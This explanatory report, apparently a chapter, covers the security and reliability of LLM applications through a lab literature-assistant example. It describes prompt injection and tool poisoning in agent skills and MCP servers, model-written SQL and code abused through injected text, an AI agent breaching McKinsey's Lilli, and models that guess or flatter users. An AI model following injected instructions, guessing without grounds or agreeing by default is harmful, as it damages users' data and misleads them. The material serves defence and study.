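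Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, looked for deliberate attacks. They used pattern matching to narrow the 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, which they ran in isolated environments with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as attacks. This count is a minimum, because the pattern matching may have missed attacks and each run lasted at most 60 seconds.

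Holzbauer and colleagues also compared flagged skills with the code repositories around them, and only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The percentage applies to flagged cases, not to all 238,180 skills in the study. The comparison could miss a careful attacker who writes a repository to match the skill.

Going by confirmed cases, well under 1% of skills in the large indexes were malicious in early 2026, but on ClawHub the share was more than 10% in the first days of February.

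### Intent and capability

A skill that runs commands on the user's computer can be useful, dangerous or both, and a single rate of "bad" skills doesn't distinguish these cases. An October 2026 study by Pandey and colleagues scored malicious intent and dangerous capability separately for 6,309 skills from skillsmp and ClawHub. An AI model read every file in each skill. The researchers then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, and for most of them a second model from another company assessed what happened.

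Each skill received a threat score for signs of malicious intent and an exposure score for how much harm its capabilities could do. The table shows how many skills had each combination of scores.

| Exposure | Benign intent | Suspicious | Malicious | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
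| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 |

Only 5.4% of the skills were suspicious or malicious, but seven in ten had at least one elevated capability. Half could run shell commands, and 13% could access credentials. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of bad intent. A marketplace that screens only for bad intent would approve all of these, including any that could do serious damage after a prompt injection. In the study, 628 skills had all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

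Of the suspect skills, 93% had high exposure, compared with 22% of the benign ones. Part of this link may come from the method, because the same model assessed both the intent and the exposure of each skill. The distinction between intent and exposure is still useful to a builder, who can often see what a skill is able to do but cannot directly check a stranger's intentions.

The 5.4% rate is less certain than it appears in the table. About a third of the skills with any threat signal were openly published tools for attacking systems, which a security tester may legitimately want. A model flagged 303 skills by reading their files, while running the skills flagged 44, and only 11 were flagged by both methods. The rate therefore depends mostly on the model's reading and is a weaker measure of malice than the 157 confirmed cases.

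The researchers read 140 of the skills classified as benign in full and found no threats that the scanner had missed. That result is compatible with a miss rate of 2.1%, or about 125 skills. The sample left out the most and least popular skills. Most of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

### Measurements of MCP servers

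Kraishan's census is the best academic counterpart to the vendors' figures on servers. He scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight classes of weakness and found a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of them. He then checked a sample of the findings by hand and corrected the rate for each class by multiplying the share of servers flagged by the share of checked findings that were genuine.

The most common weakness was a server open to the network without proper access checks. The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for it, and 71% of the checked findings were genuine, which gives a corrected rate of about 6.8%. The same correction lowered the rate for command injection, which lets outside text run as a command on the server's computer, from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrected total for high-severity weaknesses was roughly 7.6%. One person did all the checking, and the correction doesn't account for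 weaknesses the scanner missed.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers instead of reading code, and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in 414 servers on the public internet. It also found that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access. Some of those may have used another form of login, so the share open to everyone may be lower.

The evidence on tool poisoning seems to conflict. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 1,899 servers found it in 5.5%. Kraishan found none and put the upper limit at 0.027%. His limit is probably too low, because he calculated it as if he had checked the tool descriptions of all 14,353 servers, but his software recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of about 13,000 repositories. Recalculating with 4,238 gives an upper limit of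 about 0.09%, which still covers only poisoning that uses obvious wording.

Ox Security's November report, a vendor's analysis of 542,207 software components, found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers and code that runs on installation or loading in 16%. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. These are shares of the components that Ox flagged, so they don't show how common bad servers are. They do suggest that a scanner that checks only code would miss many bad servers. They are also compatible with Kraishan's result if flagged servers are rare.

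Ox also reported that it could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large registry of JavaScript software. About two-thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code. The student's PubMed server is one of these. PubMed has a free public interface for programs, so she could write her own search tool in an afternoon and stop sending her colleagues' questions to a publisher she doesn't know.

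## Flaws in the ordinary software around the model

If the student writes her own PubMed search tool, she no longer relies on a stranger's server, but she has to get the code right herself, as she already does for most of the literature assistant. Its web page, login, database and log can fail in ways that programmers knew about long before language models, and so can the libraries that connect these parts to the model. An attacker may be able to get in through one of them without using the model.

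### What security advisories record

When someone finds a flaw in an open-source package, its maintainers can publish a security advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub. The advisory lists the affected versions, a severity rating and one or more labels from a standard catalogue of programming weaknesses. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related products. They found no weakness that was new to language models. The table shows the ten most frequent labels.

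| Weakness | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 | The program runs outside text as part of its own code |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 | Loading a stored file runs instructions hidden in it |
| Command injection | 22 | Outside text becomes part of a command |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 | The same, in a command to the server itself |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | A web page runs a script that arrived as text |
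| Path traversal | 18 | A file name leads outside the permitted folder |
| Inefficient regular expression | 14 | A crafted text makes a pattern search extremely slow |
| Resource allocation without limits | 12 | The program sets no cap on the memory or other resources it hands out |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 11 | Requests can use up the server's memory or computing time |
| SQL injection | 11 | Outside text changes a database command |

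The keyword search also caught packages that have little to do with language models, so the researchers read the documentation of all 133 affected packages and set aside 33 as unrelated. They then drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260, and two of them independently classified each one using OWASP's ten risk categories for language-model applications. The two agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.76) and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

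The researchers assigned 44 advisories to "supply chain", 20 to "excessive agency" (a model with more power to act than it should have) and 18 to prompt injection. They mostly used "supply chain" for flaws in dependencies, plug-ins and connecting code, rather than for malicious suppliers. The most common weakness in that group was operating-system command injection. No advisory concerned a leaked system prompt or misinformation, probably because people rarely report these as bugs in a package.

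The study's most useful finding for builders is that advisories often omit the path an attack takes through the model. GitHub's format has no field for it, and the weakness label describes only the faulty code. Seven of the 100 advisories combined prompt injection, unsafe handling of the model's output and excessive agency. In one, an attacker's text influenced what the model wrote as input for a tool, and the application passed that input to a function that ran it as a command. In the literature assistant, the model can reach such a function after reading a stranger's paper, even if no user can reach it directly. A builder who reads only "command injection" may miss this and decide that her application is safe.

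### Flaws that need the model

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a model takes part. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components, and five researchers traced how an attack on each would proceed. Only 41 of the vulnerabilities depended on something the model wrote or decided. Another 75 were in software built on language models but could be exploited without the model, and the researchers judged the other 2,772 unrelated to language models. The 41 cases make up 1.4% of the collection but 35% of the 116 relevant vulnerabilities. The count of 41 is a minimum, because the researchers left out cases with too little evidence.

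In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven it ran a database query that the model had written, and in another seven the model selected a tool or wrote its input. In the remaining seven, the application displayed or processed the model's output unsafely.

The study compares the severity of these 41 flaws with that of flaws in language-model software that don't need the model, and with that of conventional flaws from older collections. Of the 41, 51.2% are rated Critical, the highest rating on the usual scale. The paper is inconsistent about how much higher this is than in the other two groups. The figures are 15.5% and 30.3% in the abstract, but 28.8% and 35.1% in the main text. These are probably percentage points, though neither passage is explicit, because the paper also gives the difference between average repair rates of 36.6%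 and 25.8% as 10.8%. On that reading, the Critical shares in the other two groups would be 35.7% and 20.9% using the abstract's figures, or 22.4% and 16.1% using the main text's.

| Version | Model needed | Language-model software, model not needed | Conventional software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 51.2% | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| Abstract | 51.2% | 35.7% | 20.9% |

The abstract's 15.5% also appears in the paper as a difference in repair rates, so it may be in the abstract by mistake.

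With only 41 cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 36% to 66%, rather than exactly 51.2%. The difference from conventional software holds in both versions, but the difference from other language-model software is somewhat uncertain on the abstract's figures. The model may not be the reason these flaws are so severe. Almost half of them let an attacker run code, and such flaws tend to be rated very high in any kind of software. Severity ratings also measure how much damage an attack could do, not how often anyone attempts one.

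### From a question to a damaged database

Suppose the student adds a table of the laboratory's own experiments, listing the cell line, drug, dose and result of each. She keeps it in SQLite, a database that stores everything in one file. Few of her colleagues know the query language SQL, so the model translates their questions into SQL.

The postdoctoral researcher asks which cell lines received drug X at more than 1 micromolar. The model receives her question with a description of the table and writes a query:

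`SELECT cell_line, dose FROM experiments WHERE drug = 'X' AND dose > 1`

The application sends the query to the database, and the model turns the matching rows into a sentence. This may work well for months.

But the application sends the database whatever the model writes. If a user's question or a paragraph in a retrieved paper gets the model to write a query that changes the doses or deletes the table, the database carries it out, because the student gave the application full rights to the file. The model could also write such a query by mistake. A parameterised query can't prevent this, because here the model writes the whole command.

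LlamaIndex, a widely used library for connecting models to documents and databases, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2024-12911). It ran model-written SQL on SQLite without checking it, so an attacker could use the ATTACH command, which attaches another database, to create files on the server. Ma and colleagues had an AI coding agent repair the flaw. The agent added a filter for dangerous words, which also rejected harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". The library's developers instead used a SQLite feature that allows or denies each type of action, which blocked the dangerous action while still allowing ordinary reads.

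The student can apply the same principle by opening the database as read-only, which takes about one line of code and prevents any changes. She can also validate queries with a program that parses each one and accepts only a single SELECT on permitted tables, with a time limit. For the most common questions, she could write the queries herself and let the model fill in only the drug and the dose. That makes parameterised queries possible again, but colleagues with unusual questions would have to come to her.

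Read-only access can still expose private data, because a query can return anything the application is allowed to read. The application should therefore run each query with the permissions of the person asking. A read-only query can also contain a mistake, such as a wrong comparison sign, that produces a plausible but false answer.

Programs written by a model need stronger isolation. Langroid, another framework for building such applications, had a flaw (CVE-2025-46725) that let an attacker get the model to put a harmful expression into a data calculation. The framework then evaluated the expression, which could give the attacker control of the computer. If the literature assistant wrote Python to draw graphs, the student should run that code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without passwords, network access or the laboratory's files, and delete the sandbox afterwards.

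Displaying a model's answer can be dangerous. ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models, displayed model-written HTML with sanitisation switched off, so a script in an answer could run in a user's browser. A coding agent wrote a fix that sanitised most messages but missed some that took a different route through the program. The developers' fix sanitised every message just before display.

Both failed repairs come from a larger test in which Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of coding agent and model. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model, and none repaired more than two of the seven query flaws. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, so current agents may do better. The most common type of failed patch kept the application working but still allowed part of the attack. The student could easily miss this if she tests only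 whether her colleagues' questions still work.

### Applications and the servers that run models

A laboratory that runs its own model also needs an *inference framework*, the software that loads the model and computes its replies. *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, 2025) compares 21 advisories for popular open-source applications with 29 for three inference frameworks: llama.cpp, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker kit for Python.

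The applications mainly had the same kinds of flaws as websites. The most common, with six advisories, was *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach. The literature assistant's web-page tool could have this flaw. It runs inside the university's network, so a request for an internal address might return the control page of a microscope. The fixed list of approved addresses, recommended earlier to prevent data leaks, would also block such requests.

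In the inference frameworks, ten advisories described ways to crash or overload the server and seven described ways to run an attacker's code on it. Many of these flaws involved memory-management errors, which are common in fast code written in C or C++. Some of the attacks begin with a model file, which researchers download much as they download datasets. A damaged or malicious file can trigger an error in the code that loads it. The attack can succeed before the model produces any tokens, so testing the model's answers does not protect against it. A laboratory that hosts its own model therefore becomes responsible for flaws that a company would otherwise handle.

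Fifteen of the 29 framework advisories had no weakness label. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues suggest that existing categories don't fit this software well, but a missing label is weak evidence of a new kind of flaw. Several of the unlabelled cases were plain memory errors. Others are more unusual. For example, an inference server can save time by reusing its work on texts that start the same way, so a slightly faster reply may reveal that someone else has sent the same opening, though leaks through timing are an old problem.

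The average flaw lasted 234 days in the applications and 504 days in the frameworks. The researchers counted from the release of the affected version, perhaps long before anyone knew about the flaw, so these figures don't measure how quickly developers reacted. In 19 cases, the researchers had to assume that the flaw had existed since the project's first release. A few old flaws also raise the averages. The median was only 41 days for applications, but still about 400 for frameworks. The longest case lasted 2,340 days and must belong to the SageMaker kit, since the other two frameworks appeared in 2023. The study cites averages of 40 days for open-source projects on GitHub, about two years for the Chromium browser and seven years for the encryption library OpenSSL. This range is too wide to show whether flaws in language-model software take unusually long to fix.

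### Lilli and Drift

Tens of thousands of McKinsey consultants use Lilli, the firm's internal assistant, to search its research. In February 2026, the security startup CodeWall directed an AI agent to attack Lilli without a password. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 *endpoints*, the addresses at which a program accepts requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database. It handled field values safely, with parameterised queries, but inserted field names directly into the SQL command. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the database.

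CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as exposed. The company sells this kind of testing and benefits from a dramatic story. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* mentions only the names of the documents. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall counted what an intruder could have reached and says it looked at no more than it needed. McKinsey's statement neither confirms nor disputes the counts. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended his article before publication, which makes the basic account more credible.

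The same database held Lilli's system prompts. An intruder could have changed the advice consultants received by rewriting those prompts, without touching the model. CodeWall claims that such a change would leave no log trail, but that depends on whether the database is set up to record changes. The student can avoid the problem by keeping her one-page system prompt with the program code, where a version history shows each edit, and by not giving the running application permission to change it.

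Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. To do this, they gave Drift *access tokens*, strings of characters that work like passwords for one program. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. Some tokens also gave access to a small number of Google email accounts.

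According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access to a GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, from March to June, and later reached Drift's cloud storage, where the tokens were. Google knew of at least 700 victims, including the security firms Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and Salesloft later replaced its credentials, improved its logging and limited privileges to what each function needed.

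Neither case required deceiving a language model. Lilli had a fault in its own code, while Drift's customers lost data through a supplier's account that they could neither see nor protect. The customers could still limit what each token allowed, so that a thief who stole a token for adding new sales contacts, for example, could not use it to read support tickets.

### Why a small laboratory is exposed

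None of these studies examined research groups, and their figures come mostly from popular projects with many contributors. Even in those projects, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues saw no automated security checks in the process that builds new versions. A tool that one doctoral student maintains between experiments is unlikely to have such checks either.

This problem gets worse over time, as the installed packages grow old and new advisories appear. Once the assistant works, she has good reason not to update it shortly before a paper is due, since any update might break something. After she graduates, her colleagues may go on using it for years without anyone reading the advisories. Updating doesn't always help, either, since about a fifth of the flaws that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix at the time. A shared framework can spread the maintenance over several groups, but each group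 still has to install the new versions.

Services left open to the internet are probably the greater danger. A student who wants to show the assistant to a collaborator abroad may open the server to everyone for an afternoon and forget to close it. Missing login checks turned up repeatedly in the advisories, and inadequate access checks were the most common weakness in Kraishan's census of MCP servers. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes databases of recorded audio that stayed open until an outsider reported them, and points out that logging every interaction increased the harm. The literature assistant's log contains every question her colleagues have asked, including ones about their unpublished results.

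Even a group of fifteen biologists could be a target. CodeWall's founder says the tokens for the attack on Lilli cost $20. That figure comes from a vendor and excludes the cost of developing the agent, but if running such an agent costs anywhere near that little, an attacker can try thousands of servers regardless of who owns them.

The most effective precaution is to put the assistant behind the university's VPN, a protected connection that requires a university login, so that strangers can't reach the server directly. This takes the student about an hour. The VPN doesn't stop a hidden instruction in a paper or an intruder already on the network. A free tool such as OSV-Scanner can check the installed packages every week against public lists of known flaws, though it may miss low-level libraries bundled inside other packages. The student should also delete old log entries on a schedule and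 name a colleague who will take over the assistant when she leaves. If nobody volunteers, she should switch it off and cancel its access tokens before she hands in her thesis.

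## Why next-token prediction produces confident errors

The literature assistant can report a dose that appears in none of its papers even when nobody attacks it, its software works, and every paper is sound. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a *hallucination*. Hallucinations arise mainly from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a base model learns to predict text.

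### What pretraining rewards

A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to every complete text. By the chain rule of probability, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

*p̂*(w₁w₂…wₙ) = *p̂*(w₁) × *p̂*(w₂ | w₁) × … × *p̂*(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.36.

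Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −log *p̂*(x) over texts x drawn from the distribution *p* of the training text:

L(*p̂*) = E[−log *p̂*(x)], with x drawn from *p*

With natural logarithms, a text to which the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, and a text to which it gave 1% adds 4.6. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the loss for a text is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

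Suppose a sentence about a drug continues with "reduced" in 70% of the training texts and with "increased" in the other 30%. If the model gives "reduced" a probability of *q*, its average loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave "reduced" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39, even if "reduced" were correct. The best value of *q* depends only on how often each word appears, not on which word is correct. Pretraining still teaches a model many facts, because people repeat true statements more consistently than false ones.

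A good prediction of text can still be a false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write something false, because very few of the possible combinations of person, meal, place and day ever happened.

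The false sentence is as fluent as a true one because every page of training text gives the model practice in grammar, while almost none of it covers the fact in question. It also sounds confident because published sentences rarely break off with the writer admitting they don't know, so the model gives such an ending a low probability. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, therefore warns that fluent, confident output can still be wrong.

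Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text would have the same statistical difficulty, and that people also speak one word at a time. Writing one token at a time is therefore not the main problem. However, Kalai and Vempala add that, for computational reasons, a real model can begin a sentence that has no true ending, because it has not worked out the rest in advance.

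### Facts that appear once

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. More generally, someone is calibrated if the probabilities they give to statements match how often those statements are true. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to generated text, calling a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a certain probability appear, on average, in about that fraction of natural text.

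The argument also uses a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone removes one statement at random from the training data. The chance that its fact appears nowhere in the remaining data is the share of statements whose facts appear exactly once. The next statement from the same source should have about the same chance of containing a new fact.

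A calibrated model therefore has to give roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so most of this probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

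where *n* is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement likelier than another. A birthday is a fairly good example. A sum is not, because a model can learn arithmetic and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

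### Judging a text and writing one

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to prompts, to answers such as "I don't know", and to errors of every kind. They did so by comparing the task of writing a text with the task of judging whether a text is valid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training distribution *p* contains only valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. For the judging task, half the examples come from *p* and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model serves as the judge, accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E| and otherwise rejecting it. If err_iiv is the share of examples it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then for every model

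err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is |*p̂*(T) − *p*(T)|, where T is the set of texts the judge accepts. It measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an error. Each accepted error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the judging task, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. The second is rejecting valid texts. If the rejected valid texts make up a certain share of natural text, a calibrated model must give about the same total probability to all the texts the judge rejects. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

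For a single birthday, the bound can nearly equal the model's actual error rate. Suppose a woman's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. No date reaches it, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges half the examples, and δ is zero. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

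A model that always answers "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, because that answer counts as valid. The model puts all its probability on an answer that never appears in the training data for this question, so δ equals 1 and the bound, which still holds, falls below zero.

Pretraining keeps δ small. Multiplying the probability of every accepted text by a number *s*, then rescaling so that the total is still 1, can change the loss. At *s* = 1, the rate of change is *p̂*(T) − *p*(T), which is δ up to sign. If δ isn't zero, a small change in *s* would reduce the loss, so training has not yet minimised it.

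The inequality assumes error-free training data. When applied to prompts, it also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it does not hold.

For arbitrary facts, they derive a more specific bound. If each question has one correct answer chosen at random, then with a probability of at least 99%

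err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and sr is the *singleton rate*, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%, so as a rule of thumb the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

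The full formula, however, gives no minimum for 1,000 statements, because the third term alone is 2.4. The bound becomes useful only with far more data. In the table, the singleton rate is always 20%, each question has 364 wrong answers, and δ is zero. The last column comes from a companion result on the best a calibrated model can do.

| Birthday statements | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate that some calibrated model can stay below |
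|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No minimum | 61.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The singleton rate also depends on whether one counts statements or facts. If the data gave 200 birthdays once and 800 others twice, the rate would be 20% of the 1,000 facts but 11% of the 1,800 statements. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction when they write of 20% of "birthday facts".

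The singleton rate for capital cities is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Invented scientific references are among the best-known hallucinations, although the theory predicts few errors there too, since a paper's title usually appears on its authors' web pages, in databases and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. The remedy is an ordinary database of titles, such as PubMed, which is available to the student.

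Other errors arise because the model is badly suited to the task. In ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model* trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer, counts reliably because it spells the word first. Neither kind of error requires a fact that appears only once in the training data.

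### Why later training does not remove the errors

Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models," the 2025 paper describes a system that cannot hallucinate. The system looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". The paper uses "base model" for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining, whereas the literature assistant's base model has had later training as well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The paper's example is sound, but a system that can answer so few questions would make a poor literature assistant.

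Later training reduces hallucination, partly by moving the model away from the distribution of its pretraining text. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. However, a model that loses calibration in the sense used in the bound can still accurately report its confidence to users.

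This training can also introduce errors. According to the guide for life scientists, models trained on human feedback tend to agree with the user, so a researcher who asks whether her interpretation is right may get a yes whether or not it is. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. The student should therefore check whether her 600 examples teach the model only house style or also new facts.

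The paper attributes the remaining errors to how developers grade their models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

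The 2025 preprint proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model is right with probability *c*, answering earns it *c* − (1 − *c*) × t/(1 − t) points on average. This is above zero when *c*(1 − t) > (1 − *c*)t, which simplifies to *c* > t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. At 80% confidence, a model that answers would lose 1 point on average. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, which the preprint misprints as 2.

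In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The test used 4,326 obscure questions from SimpleQA, such as which years Santa Anna was Mexico's vice president. The paper gives scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers.

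| Model | Correct | Correct with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy by seven percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

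This is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. It does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from such scores. Measuring that would require training the same model under both grading systems. Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Newer models have since replaced all four.

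The student could use the same rule to test the assistant. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, an assistant that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets 5 wrong scores 50, while one that answers 80 correctly and abstains on 20 scores 80. The right penalty depends on how badly a wrong dose would affect the laboratory.

### Answers that are hard because they are unlikely

Pretraining affects even tasks with one definite answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even if probability had nothing to do with the task. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding works the same way whether the hidden message is ordinary or strange, but the models' accuracy varied substantially with the probability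 of the message.

A year later the group repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview was often much better than earlier models but had the same weakness. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

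How common the task was mattered less. Earlier models were far better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. The o1-preview model scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, though it needed far more tokens for second letters. A gap in accuracy reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

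Nobody seems to have published the same tests on a 2026 model, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains. A model that can run code can decode a shift cipher with a short program, which removes the problem for that task. Reading a paper is harder to do with a program. If the effect carries over to summaries, the assistant would be most likely to misreport unexpected results, such as a drug working at an unusually low dose, and these are often the ones researchers most need to get right.

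### Do errors have to compound?

A popular argument that long answers must go wrong assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent of one another, and that the model never corrects one. Under those assumptions, if each step is right with probability 0.99, then 100 steps are all right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 1,000 steps with probability 0.00004. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the argument well known in 2023 as a reason to abandon models that write token by token.

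DeepSeek-R1's letter count casts doubt on these assumptions. Its reasoning in the published example was presumably 377 tokens long. With a 1% risk of a fatal error at each token, it would finish correctly about 2% of the time, but Kalai and colleagues describe its counting as reliable. Most tokens can vary without making the answer wrong, and a model that spells out a word can correct a mistake by starting again.

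CodeWall's two-hour attack on McKinsey's assistant Lilli is an example of a longer task. The agent presumably sent many requests that failed and used the replies to choose its next request. A single success reported by a vendor is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that an agent can complete a long task without getting every step right.

Errors are not independent either. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examined small models trained on synthetic school mathematics and found that many of their reasoning mistakes were systematic. The researchers could detect some of these mistakes in the model's internal activity before it wrote the first step. Typically, the model treated a quantity as necessary, or as ready to calculate, when it was not.

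Systematic errors can make long answers more reliable on average than the simple formula suggests. Suppose a model never errs on half of its problems and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 100 steps correctly on about 57% of problems, compared with 37% under the formula. At 1,000 steps, it still succeeds on about 50% of problems, while the formula gives almost zero. However, further attempts at the difficult half will often fail in the same way.

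Early errors matter. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B was more likely to reach a wrong final answer if its first reasoning step pointed to a wrong answer. Hard problems could explain part of this link, since they make both the first step and the final answer more likely to be wrong, but the link appeared at several levels of difficulty.

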